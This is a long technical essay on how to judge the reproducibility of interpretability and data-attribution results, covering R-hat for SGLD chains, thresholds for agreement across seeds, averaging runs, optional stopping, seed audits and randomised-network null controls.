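### R-hat and the region that every chain misses

Gelman and Rubin introduced the standard check on agreement between chains in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (1992). They start several chains at widely scattered points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. In its usual form, the statistic is

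R-hat = √{[((*T* − 1)/*T*) *W* + *V*] / *W*}

where *T* is the number of draws per chain, *W* is the average variance within a chain, and *V* is the variance of the chains' means. If long chains have all settled into the same distribution, *V* is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1.

Statisticians long accepted R-hat values below 1.1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues recommended a limit of 1.01 in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2021), along with at least four chains. For long chains, a limit of 1.1 allows the standard deviation of the chain means to reach 46% of the standard deviation within a chain, while 1.01 allows 14%. The 2021 version also splits each chain in half, which helps detect chains all drifting in the same direction.

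R-hat cannot detect a region that no chain has visited. A formula in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could matter for influence. Suppose the weights should spend half their time in each of two regions, and the covariance between two losses is 0.1 within each region. Moving from the first region to the second raises one average loss by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The overall covariance is then

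0.1 + ½ × ½ × (1) × (−1) = −0.15

If all the chains stayed in the first region, they would agree on a covariance of 0.1 and have an R-hat of about 1, but the estimated influence would have the wrong sign.

Scattered starting points are the main protection against this, but in the algorithm that Kreer and colleagues give, every chain starts at *w*\*. That is a natural choice for a distribution centred on *w*\*, but it makes agreement between chains easier to reach. It can also bias all the chains in the same way. If most losses rise as a chain moves away from the trained weights, the early draws will show a positive covariance even between unrelated examples. Discarding those draws reduces the problem, and the published settings discard between 0 and 150 draws per chain.

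Two chains can have the same average for each loss but different covariances between the losses, so an auditor checking an influence score should calculate R-hat for the product of the two losses, after subtracting the overall mean from each.

### Step size, temperature and localisation

The inverse temperature and the localisation are part of the definition of the distribution, so changing either changes the target quantity. The step size should affect only how accurately the chain samples that distribution. For a single weight in a quadratic valley of curvature μ, let *k* = *nβ*μ + γ. The correct variance of the draws is 1/*k*, but SGLD with exact gradients settles at

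1 / [*k*(1 − ε*k*/4)]

When ε*k* is 1, the variance is a third too large in every chain, and when it is 4, the chain no longer settles. Rerunning with half the step size would reveal this error, but changing only the seed would not.

The effect of the settings seems to depend on the model. Kreer and colleagues varied the temperature and localisation for an image classifier and used the linear datamodelling score (LDS) to compare the influence scores with retrained models. After they discarded the first 100 draws, the LDS was stable wherever the loss had converged, although some settings diverged. When they repeated the experiment with five seeds, the LDS varied substantially, but it rose and fell together for the Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC. The variation therefore came mostly from something the two methods shared, such as the trained models, rather than from the sampler.

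The results were worse for language models. On Pythia-14M, the best LDS after a wide search of settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor sampling and expect better samplers to close it. For now, auditors have no established settings for applying the method to a language model. Baker and colleagues also say that the effect of SGLD settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood, and they caution that averaging over chains only partly solves the problem of correlated draws.

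Consistent scores weren't necessarily useful either. On Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found the Bayesian scores more consistent across settings than those from EK-FAC, which sometimes gave different results when rerun with the same settings. But the top three examples each method picked from a pool of 400 had no obvious connection to the text in question.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) provides a benchmark in which theory gives the exact LLC, so researchers can compare a sampler's estimate with the true value as well as with other runs.

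### When two methods give opposite signs

For a picture of a lemon, the Bayesian influence function scored training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues found a similar reversal for a picture of a bird. They suggest that both methods may be right at different levels of detail. Images of oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder for the model to tell one fruit from another.

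Lee and colleagues saw influence change sign during training in a small network that learned about animals and plants. At first, while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow". It became harmful once the network started to separate mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining showed a similar pattern, so the change of sign was not an artefact of the sampler. Two runs that use different checkpoints could therefore give opposite signs and both be correct.

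The two methods can also differ in sign at a single checkpoint. If the draws are roughly normal around *w*\*, the leading term of the Bayesian influence is the classical influence function with γ added to the Hessian. The next term depends on the curvature of the two losses. For example, if the draws of a single weight have a variance of 1, and the losses have gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 and a curvature of 0.5 each, the classical term is +0.01 and the curvature term is −½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. The total is −0.115, so the example is helpful by the Bayesian score but harmful by the classical score.

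Nobody has shown that this explains the lemon. As with TracIn and classical influence functions, more runs may not settle the disagreement. To find out what removing the oranges would do, an auditor has to retrain the model without them.

### How far the draws move in Pythia-1B

Averages over nearby weights describe the trained model only if the sampled weights stay close enough to behave like it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using the task of closing nested brackets. They set limits on how much a sample could change the model's predictions, loss and accuracy, and on how far it could move the weights. They then ran SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four stages of training, with two chains each.

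With the standard localisation of γ = 100, none of the 48 chains ended within the limits at any of the four combinations of step size and temperature. The table shows medians for one of the two temperatures, *nβ* = 636, and for a much tighter localisation. The limit on the change in predictions was 0.02 nats, a unit used here to measure how much two probability distributions differ.

| Localisation | Step size | Shift relative to typical weight | Change in predictions (nats) | Chains within limits |
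|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 2.96 × | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 6.88 × | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 × | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

Noise accounts for almost all of the weights' movement under the standard localisation. Without the loss gradient, the update rule predicts that the weights move 2.33 times as far in 160 steps with the larger step size as with the smaller one. The measured ratio was 2.32.

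Tighter localisation keeps the chains within the limits, but Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the shift to a twentieth of a typical weight takes a γ of about 700,000. At that value, the pull towards *w*\* overwhelms the loss gradient, and the chain samples only the prior, a round cloud of random weights whose shape does not depend on the data. Influence scores from such draws would still contain some information, but to first order the formula reduces to −*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ/γ, where *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the gradients of the two losses. This is gradient similarity, which the auditor could calculate without sampling.

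Agreement between chains would not reveal that they had moved too far from *w*\* or that localisation was too tight. One attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights. If each weight receives independent noise of equal size, the total distance from *w*\* varies between chains by only about 0.05%, so the distances agree closely even when they are much too large. Under tight localisation, the chains agree because they all sample the same simple distribution.

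The LLC estimates show that wrong estimates can agree with each other. A true LLC cannot be negative, but under the standard localisation the estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases, depending on the settings. At the smaller step size, SGLD had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket data, so the average loss fell below its starting value. A gate requiring the cases to agree on the sign would have passed most of these estimates.

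A stricter test on the same model gave a similar result. Ji and colleagues used a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move, ran four chains and required an R-hat below 1.01. They report that the chains for MLP blocks left the region that preserved the model's predictions when the widest moves were allowed. Even so, at one temperature, 13 of the 18 MLP results passed the convergence test for the loss.

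Rankings can also be stable while chains are still drifting. In an earlier sweep with a much weaker loss term, the average loss rose between the first and second halves of the last 60 draws in 90.5% of cases. Estimates from only those 60 draws were typically 1.89 times as large as estimates from all draws, but the ranking of the components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. Kreer and colleagues used localisations between 300 and 50,000, which Ji and colleagues did not test. With small steps, a localisation of γ alone limits each weight's typical shift to about 1/√γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 100 and 0.0045 at γ = 50,000. The published influence scores may therefore come from draws much closer to the trained model than those Ji and colleagues tested. Researchers can check this by reporting how far the draws move the weights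 and how much they change the predictions.

### Separate chains with the same random numbers

R-hat and the seed-to-seed correlation both assume that runs have independent errors. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues compared a joint LLC estimate for eight attention heads with the sum of the eight single-head estimates. Each estimate used four chains, with the same four seeds reused for every estimate. The shared random numbers could therefore push all eight single-head estimates in the same direction.

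An appendix allows for correlation between the errors by adding the standard errors instead of treating them as independent. At training step 32,000, the joint estimate was 1.798 ± 0.009 and the sum was 1.837 ± 0.013, where 0.013 is the total of the eight separate errors. If those errors were equal and independent, the gap of 0.039 would be about 3.9 standard errors. Allowing for any correlation reduces it to 1.8. At the end of training, the gap was 5.7 times the error calculated this way, so that result still holds.

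Reusing seeds can make a reproducibility gate too easy to pass. If half the variance in a set of scores is run noise, independent runs would have an *r* of 0.5. If shared random numbers give the noise in two runs a correlation of 0.6, *r* rises to 0.8, although neither run is more accurate. Different seeds do not always prevent this. In the SGLD sweep, the two chains had different noise but saw the batches in the same order, so their agreement could not show whether that order mattered.

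## Choosing the threshold, the number of runs and the consequence of failing

Two runs can agree well by one measure and badly by another. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied when a small Llama model refuses a request. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from 75 sparse autoencoder features, where a positive weight predicts refusal and a negative weight predicts compliance. They then used the weights to trace how individual fine-tuning examples would change the model's refusals.

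They refitted the regression on three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts to see how much the weights depended on the prompts. The table compares the samples and includes the approximate values expected from unrelated sets of weights.

| Measure | Between samples | By chance | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 77–80% | 56% | This feature predicts refusal (or compliance) |
| Cosine of all 75 weights | 0.79–0.81 | above 0 | The weights as a whole form a similar pattern |
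| Jaccard index, top 20 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.16 | These 20 features are the most important |
| Jaccard index, top 5 | 0.25–0.67 | 0.04 | These five features are the most important |

The signs seem to agree best, but much of that agreement is chance. In a fit to a larger set of prompts, 50 of the 75 weights were negative. If each sample gave two thirds of its features a negative sign at random, two samples would still agree on (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%, of them. The usual correction is

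corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance agreement gives 0.48 to 0.55 for the signs and 0.22 to 0.66 for the top five, so the best pair of top-five lists agreed more than the signs did. Without the correction, a gate can pass pure noise. For example, if 95% of weights are negative in each run, random signs agree 90.5% of the time.

Two lists of five features share two features at an overlap of 0.25 and four at 0.67. One feature for short instructions and one for questions about religious or ethnic groups were in the top five in all three small samples. A third feature, a weak detector of general requests for information, had the largest weight in a fit to 5,326 prompts but was outside the top ten in one of the small samples. An analyst could therefore defend naming the two recurring features, but not a list of five.

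Agreement on the weights also did not extend to the training examples. Habibi and colleagues compared the influence scores of examples that teach refusal with those of harmless examples. The gap between the two groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations depending on the sample of prompts, so even the group with the higher scores changed. The researchers recommend larger evaluation sets.

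### Where the cut-offs come from

Most published cut-offs are conventions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's standards as "still evolving". Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance*, a guide to evaluating circuits, grades results by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across seeds divided by the mean. *XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which explains models that estimate a person's age from brain scans, requires four of five training seeds to agree on the direction of an effect.

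| Source | Cut-off | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | A tentative suggestion |
| Mechanistic Validity | Variation below 0.02 is negligible, above 0.08 is high | No reason given |
| Qiao and colleagues | Same sign in four of five seeds | Random signs pass 37.5% of the time |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Top-list overlap at least twice chance | Tied to chance, but very low |
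| Li | Cosine of 0.96 (decoder) and 0.71 (encoder) | Fitted to the effects of deleting features |

Only Li's cut-offs come from the intended use, but they still depend on a conventional choice of how large a difference to tolerate between the effects of deleting two matched features.

A cut-off can mislead if it isn't chosen for a specific use. Suppose two circuits have average faithfulness scores of 0.90 and 0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.017 across samples of prompts. The coefficient of variation is 0.019 for both, so Mechanistic Validity would label the seed effect negligible and single-seed results trustworthy. But if the two scores vary independently, the worse circuit scores higher on about a third of seeds. The guide has a separate rule for such comparisons, which requires the same circuit to score higher on every seed, with 20 seeds by default.

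A threshold of 0.8 also requires different amounts of agreement on different measures. If the auditor's 1,000 influence scores are roughly normal and two runs correlate at *r* = 0.8, their top-ten lists share only about four examples. Sharing six, as the auditor's two lists did, requires an *r* of about 0.92, and a Jaccard index of 0.8 requires nine shared examples. An auditor should therefore base the cut-off on what the report claims. If the report names ten documents, the cut-off should limit how many of the ten may change in another run.

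### Averaging runs before comparing them

A result that fails a gate on single runs may pass once the researcher averages several of them. In the model of the score from the first section, averaging *k* independent runs divides the noise variance by *k* and leaves the target quantity and the shared bias unchanged. Putting Var(*e*)/*k* in place of Var(*e*) in the formula for *r* gives

reliability of *k* runs = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

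The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use, gives the reliability of an average of *k* runs as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between two single runs. Reliability here means the correlation between two independent averages of *k* runs each. At *r* = 0.5, a single run fails a threshold of 0.8, but the mean of five runs has a reliability of 2.5/3, or 0.83, and passes.

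Whoever sets the gate has to specify whether it applies to single runs or to their average. If the auditor publishes the average of five runs, requiring single runs to agree at 0.8 is too strict. If the auditor will use the output of only one run, the gate has to apply to single runs.

Rearranging the formula gives 4(1 − *r*)/*r* as the number of runs needed for a reliability of 0.8, which is four runs at *r* = 0.5, 16 at *r* = 0.2 and 76 at *r* = 0.05. Any method with an *r* above zero can pass with enough runs, so a pass may reflect the researcher's computing budget more than the quality of the method. Publishing *r* and *k* alongside the average lets readers judge how much of the reliability came from adding runs.

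The formula also assumes that the average is worth reporting. The TCAV test on 500 runs could give a stable mean even when almost half the runs gave the opposite result. If retrained models fall into two groups, their average may not describe any of them.

### How much a few agreeing runs prove

Three runs that all support a result are weak evidence that most runs would support it. If each run supports the result with probability *p*, all three do so with probability *p*³. At *p* = 0.37 this is 5%, so at the 5% level three out of three is compatible with a result that most runs would contradict. The table extends this calculation and also shows how often random signs would all match and how often all runs would support a good result, defined as one that 95% of runs support.

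| Runs, all agreeing | Lowest compatible rate | Random signs all match | Good result passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 25% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 6% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.0002% | 36% |
| 59 | 0.95 | practically never | 5% |

Ruling out rates below 0.95 takes 59 agreeing runs out of 59. A result with a true rate of exactly 0.95 would manage that only about 5% of the time, and it would fail a 20-seed rule like the one in the Mechanistic Validity guide 64% of the time. Because requiring unanimity is weak with three runs but harsh with 20, it makes more sense to allow some disagreement when there are many runs. Allowing one run to disagree raises the number needed to rule out rates below 0.95 from 59 to 93.

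These counts assume independent trials, but pairs that share a run are not independent. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and one run that disagrees with the rest accounts for nine disagreeing pairs. Agreement across all 45 pairs is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement across 45 independent comparisons.

### The price of a close result

The closer a result is to the threshold, the more it costs to settle. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, proved a lower limit on this cost. Take a test that wrongly accepts a claim with probability at most α, and that is sure to accept the true claim in question eventually. On average it needs at least

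log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials. *D*\* is the information distance to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false, or how much evidence each trial gives on average against that mechanism. For a true agreement rate *p* and a threshold *c*, it is *p* log(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)]. The table applies this to the claim that the agreement rate is above 0.8, with α = 0.05.

| True agreement rate | Minimum average number of comparisons |
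|---|---|
| 1.00 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 82 |
| 0.85 | 358 |
| 0.82 | about 2,300 |
| 0.81 | about 9,500 |

Near the threshold, the number of runs needed to tell which side the true agreement rate is on grows as the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, so halving the distance requires about four times as many runs. Ten or twenty runs cannot distinguish a rate of 0.79 from one of 0.81. If the only verdicts were "pass" and "fail", chance would decide such cases, so the gate also needs an "undecided" verdict.

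The number of trials needed depends on how far the true success rate is from the threshold, and the reported result doesn't always show that distance. He and colleagues define a circuit's size as the smallest number of attention heads that carry the answer. To test a set of heads, they replace its outputs with those from a different prompt and count how often the model switches to that prompt's answer. Suppose a set has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Certifying that two heads are enough takes at least 58 trials on average if the best pair succeeds 98% of the time, and at least about 1,260 if it succeeds 92% of the time, though the reported size is two in both cases.

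When He and colleagues estimated circuit sizes from 100 prompts without such a certificate, they accepted false claims near the threshold 38% of the time. One likely reason is that they picked the best of many candidate sets on the same prompts, and the best score is partly luck.

Researchers can also use the theory to estimate how much testing a claim will need. He and colleagues recorded claims about seven language models, along with the amount of testing they predicted for each, then tested the claims with live interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims, about nine in ten of them within the predicted range. An auditor could make a similar estimate before deciding whether to pursue a close result.

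### Adding runs until they agree

A researcher who gets two positive runs and a negative one may suspect that something went wrong with the negative one, add two more runs, and accept the result if four of the five agree. If the signs are random, all three initial runs agree 25% of the time, and allowing the two extra runs raises the pass rate to 44%. If the researcher instead continues for up to ten runs and stops as soon as three in a row agree, random signs pass 83% of the time, yet either report would seem to meet the rule.

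*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a milder case. It tests whether the internal routing of image classifiers reveals anything about the classifiers' errors beyond what their outputs show. A result is accepted if it is significant for at least two training seeds. Most model families had three seeds, but one got two more after a borderline result in an earlier analysis, and the rule still required two, now out of five.

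If each seed has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, this change roughly triples the chance of a false pass, from 0.18% to 0.59%. In the later test, the family passed for two ways of describing the classifier's output. Both passes depended on seeds 3 and 4, which are apparently the two added seeds. Liang and colleagues disclose this history and note that the rule does not require a majority. The results may well be real, since the false-pass rate is still small, but they would not have passed with the original three seeds.

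Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using a test that allows for repeated checking. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives both kinds of test for the average of any score between 0 and 1. The score can be 1 for each comparison that agrees and 0 for each that doesn't. With the sample size fixed in advance, a confidence interval of ±*w* at the 95% level takes

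*n* = log(40) / (2*w*²)

comparisons, or 738 for ±0.05 (this simple bound holds for any distribution and is therefore conservative). It covers one look at the data, after all 738 comparisons. It does not allow an auditor to check after every ten and stop when the result looks good.

A confidence sequence lets the auditor stop at any time, because it gives an interval after each comparison and all the intervals are correct together with 95% probability. Asiaee's simplest version gives each successive interval a smaller share of the allowed 5% error probability. Its interval is ±0.11 after 738 comparisons, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,200. A more refined version, which narrows faster when the scores vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer comparisons in his experiments.

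### Auditing the seeds

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. After finishing their analysis, Liang and colleagues listed every seed that it had used and looked for repeats. In one part of the study, the seed for the random controls was

700,000 + 1,000 × model + 7 × view + repetition

where "view" numbers the ways of describing the classifier's output. Repetition 7 of view 0 therefore has the same seed as repetition 0 of view 1. The audit found 558 control seeds that two to four records shared. Two benchmarks had also used identical random permutations, so Liang and colleagues now treat the second as a reanalysis of the first, not as independent confirmation.

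Runs need to be compared by hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files) as well as by seed number. Earlier in the project, one trained model that was supposed to be a separate run turned out to have exactly the same weights as another, and the team replaced it with a newly trained one. Comparing hashes would have revealed the copy, but a list of seeds might not have.

Duplicate runs weaken small studies most. If two of three runs are duplicates, unanimous agreement requires only two independent runs to agree. Random signs would agree half the time in that case, compared with a quarter of the time across three independent runs. An auditor can reduce the risk of duplicates by generating all the random streams from a single root seed with software designed for the purpose, as Liang and colleagues recommend, and then checking that the outputs differ.

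### A gate built on the weakest score

XAI-Refine, a system by Qiao and colleagues, analyses models that estimate age from the connections between 81 brain regions. It includes a check on explanations that other researchers could adapt. The system turns explanations that pass into questions for a literature search, then retrains the model to bring it closer to the published evidence. An explanation that passes wrongly could therefore change the model.

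The gate gives each explanation three scores between 0 and 1:

- Support is the share of usable runs that agree with the explanation.
- Coverage is the share of all runs in which the measurement was possible.
- Stability is 1 − *m*/(*M* + *m*), where *M* is the median size of the effect and *m* is the median distance of the runs from their median.

The explanation's reproducibility score is the lowest of its coverage, stability and support. Suppose five seeds give a connection effects of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and −0.02. Coverage is 1, and stability is 0.92 because it is based on medians, which one outlying run barely affects. Support is 0.8, so the reproducibility score is also 0.8.

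Taking the minimum prevents a good score from making up for a bad one. If only two of five runs allow the measurement and they agree closely, the scores might be 1, 0.4 and 0.95. Their average is 0.78, but the gate uses 0.4. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) use a harmonic mean for CircuitKIT's optional reliability index. The harmonic mean of these three scores is 0.66. Their index also rescales the rank correlation between runs so that zero becomes 0.5. A method whose rankings are unrelated from run to run could therefore score 0.71 if its other two components were both 0.9.

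An explanation also has to pass a separate test of faithfulness. Some of the simpler models that Qiao and colleagues compared show why. Explanations of XGBoost recurred on new data every time. But a small change to a named connection moved the prediction in the stated direction only 13% of the time. (The test is hard on tree models, whose predictions change in steps, so that small changes often have no effect at all.)

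To test the gate, Qiao and colleagues measured how often explanations recurred on new participants and in new training runs. An explanation counted as recurring if its connection was among the top 5% and its effect had the same direction. A random connection would meet both criteria about 2.5% of the time. The recurrence rate was 11% for explanations from a single run, 45% after combining runs and 65% with the full procedure.

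The first increase is good evidence for combining runs, but it is less clear that the gate caused the second. The full procedure kept 29 explanations, down from 32. Even if none of the three dropped explanations had recurred, removing them would have raised the rate only to about 50%. The figures for the full procedure also exactly match those for the final, retrained model, so some of the improvement may come from the retraining.

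The candidates were the top 1% of 3,240 connections, or about 32, and 29 of them passed the four-of-five rule on direction. Random signs pass this rule 37.5% of the time, so only about 12 would have passed by chance. Most of the 29 must therefore have a consistent direction, although the rule is too weak to identify which ones.

The auditor could adapt this gate to the list of ten training documents. Suppose the auditor fixes 20 runs and a threshold of 0.8 in advance, and defines support as the share of runs in which a document makes the top ten. One document makes it in 19 runs, with a stability of 0.91, so its score is 0.91 and it passes. Another makes it in 12 runs, so it scores at most 0.6 and fails. The first result is still somewhat uncertain, because 19 out of 20 is compatible at the 5% level with a true rate of 0.78, which is below the threshold. The auditor could report the document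 with that caveat, or run more seeds under a rule that corrects for testing the result a second time.

### Inflated effects and missing failures

Effects that pass a gate tend to look larger than they are, because the noise that helped them pass is still in the reported numbers. Suppose an effect has a true size of 1 and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a gate requires both of two runs to be positive, the average measured effect among results that pass is about 1.29. If it requires both runs to exceed 2, the average is 2.53.

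A researcher can avoid this inflation by using one set of runs to decide whether to report an effect and a new set to estimate its size. Qiao and colleagues similarly reserve additional seeds for confirmation.

A gate can also make published results misleading if the claims that fail it go unreported. Suppose a team tests 100 claims, of which 20 are real and have the right sign in 95% of runs, while the other 80 have a random sign in each run. If three runs must all agree on the sign, about 17 real claims pass along with 20 false ones. With five runs, 15 or 16 real claims pass along with five false ones. With ten runs, hardly any false claims pass, but eight of the 20 real ones fail too. A reader who sees only the claims that passed cannot judge how many are likely to be false without knowing that the team tested 100.

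XAI-Refine prevents failed explanations from affecting the model but keeps them in an audit trail. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the whole field, a public platform for negative results, replications and criticism. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Rerunning either study with new seeds might not have exposed this problem.

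Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they oppose standards based on arbitrary preferences. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is open to both objections. Researchers who use one can at least publish the score and explain why they chose that threshold.

### Withholding a result or reporting its spread

For a research paper, reporting how much results vary between runs is usually better than withholding those that fall below a threshold. CircuitKIT measures the overlap and rank correlation between circuits from different samples of data, and Seth and colleagues set no pass mark for either. Reporting the measured values keeps information that a pass-or-fail verdict would discard. A reader who wants to know whether a behaviour depends on early or late layers may be content with an overlap of 0.5, while one who plans to delete particular connections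 may want 0.95. Reporting the values also avoids giving scores of 0.79 and 0.81 different verdicts.

Its weakness is that people may ignore the spread. A later summary or software tool may keep the ten named documents and drop the error bars.

Graded labels are more likely to stay with a result when it is copied, and they can include advice on what to do next. The Mechanistic Validity guide advises users to trust a single seed when variation is negligible, to report the mean and standard deviation when it is moderate, and to average over seeds or use more prompts when it is high. This suits software that people run many times without studying the statistics. However, three labels require two arbitrary thresholds instead of one.

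Abstaining on individual components works best when only part of a result is stable. In the refusal study, an analyst could name the two features that appeared in every top-five list and say nothing about the rest. Certified Circuits does this for the components of a circuit. Researchers then have to check that the remaining components still explain the behaviour and that abstaining hasn't removed the rare features they were looking for.

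A strict gate makes most sense when a result triggers an action before anyone weighs the evidence, as in XAI-Refine or a system that automatically deletes training examples. Acting on a false result may damage the model, which is worse than missing an opportunity by withholding a weak one. A gate would also be reasonable for a statement that names a person or a data supplier as the cause of a failure, because readers will remember the name longer than the caveat.

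The computing required limits all of these options. Resampling stored edge scores takes almost none, but other reruns need a new model each time. Seth and colleagues leave to future work any large-scale measurement of how much the effects of editing a model vary across repeated circuit searches. A strict agreement requirement would favour well-funded laboratories and methods with no randomness. Ridge regression, for example, gave perfectly repeatable explanations in the brain-age study, but its predictions were off by 5.8 years on average, compared with 4.4 for the final XAI-Refine model.

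If an auditor can do only three runs, it is better to publish all three and make a modest claim than to report the result only if the runs agree. Three runs can reveal a result that changes completely from seed to seed, but agreement among them doesn't establish that the next 20 would agree.

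## Errors that every run shares

Even if the auditor could afford unlimited runs and they all agreed, the ten named documents could be almost entirely wrong. In the model of the score from the first section, let the true effect of removing a document have a variance of 1 across the 1,000 documents. Suppose the method also overrates long documents, which adds an unrelated shared bias with a variance of 4, and that run noise has a variance of 0.25. Then

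correlation between two runs = (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 0.25) = 0.95

correlation of one run with the target quantity = 1 / √(1 + 4 + 0.25) = 0.44

If the scores are roughly normal, the top-ten lists from two runs will share about seven documents, but each list will contain only about one of the ten documents with the largest true effects.

Averaging over more seeds reduces only the seed variance of 0.25. Averaging five runs raises the correlation with the target from 0.436 to 0.445, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.447. Two such five-run averages would correlate at 0.99, so averaging makes the results agree more closely but hardly improves the list.

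*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) describes the extreme case, an explainer that draws one random vector and returns it for every input and every model. It satisfies three of the paper's reliability axioms simply because its output never changes. (It fails another, which concerns redundant input features.)

### Four kinds of error

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and separates four kinds of failure:

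| Failure | Example | Do new seeds reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance or on uncorrected tests | Different prompts give different circuits | Only the part that the seed controls |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A straight line fitted to a U-shaped curve | No, every run finds the same line |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two redundant edges completes a circuit | Only if runs happen to choose differently |
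| Mismatch: the measured quantity is not the one in the claim | A probe reads a property that the model never uses | No |

The paper's simplest demonstration shows that changing the seed may cover little of the first kind. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and correlated the main patterns in each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which should remove these correlations. Rerunning the analysis on the same network and sentences would give the same correlations every time, but new sentences would show that most of them were due to chance.

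Runs can also agree perfectly when the result is non-identifiable. In an example from the paper, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's output, so a search that always tries deleting A first will report B in every run. There is no single correct *t* for the runs to approach, so the model of the score does not apply.

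If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the effects of all such interventions.

Several other checks can expose errors that seeds leave hidden, but each has its own blind spot:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Scores that a method reaches with nothing to find | Errors in an explanation that beats the null |
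| Planted ground truth | The total error on the planted case | Errors that arise only in real models |
| Intervention | Explanations that predict the wrong response to a change | Pathways that the change itself activates |
| Second method | Biases that the methods do not share | Biases from a common assumption |
| Varying a fixed choice | Bias that depends on that choice | Bias that all the options have in common |

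### Controls with nothing to find

A null model turns the salmon into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many randomised copies, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21, or 0.048.

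The researchers used 100 random networks in each of three probing experiments. In the first, on 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than chance, but they did not significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the result does not show that training added nothing. In the second, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random networks. Much of the part-of-speech information is already in the network's input and survives a pass through random layers. Probe results could therefore agree across seeds and still reveal little about what BERT had computed.

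The conclusion that the test supports depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better. This comparison measures what the trained later layers add to the embeddings. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the null would have been easier to beat, and a significant result would not have shown whether the information came from the embeddings or the later layers.

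Dead-salmon artefacts can survive a test against fully randomised networks, although the paper says none can. A test at the 5% level can still pass up to one random network in 20, and the risk rises if a researcher tests each layer separately. Beating a random network is also a low bar, as the researchers say. The gradient-size control for reinforcement-learning rollouts was harder to beat because it contained real information about when training happened.

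In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger nulls by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with some parts held at or near random values. One kind had fixed random decoder directions. Another could adjust its decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had fixed random encoder rows, which largely determine when each feature fires.

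The table shows results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
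|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
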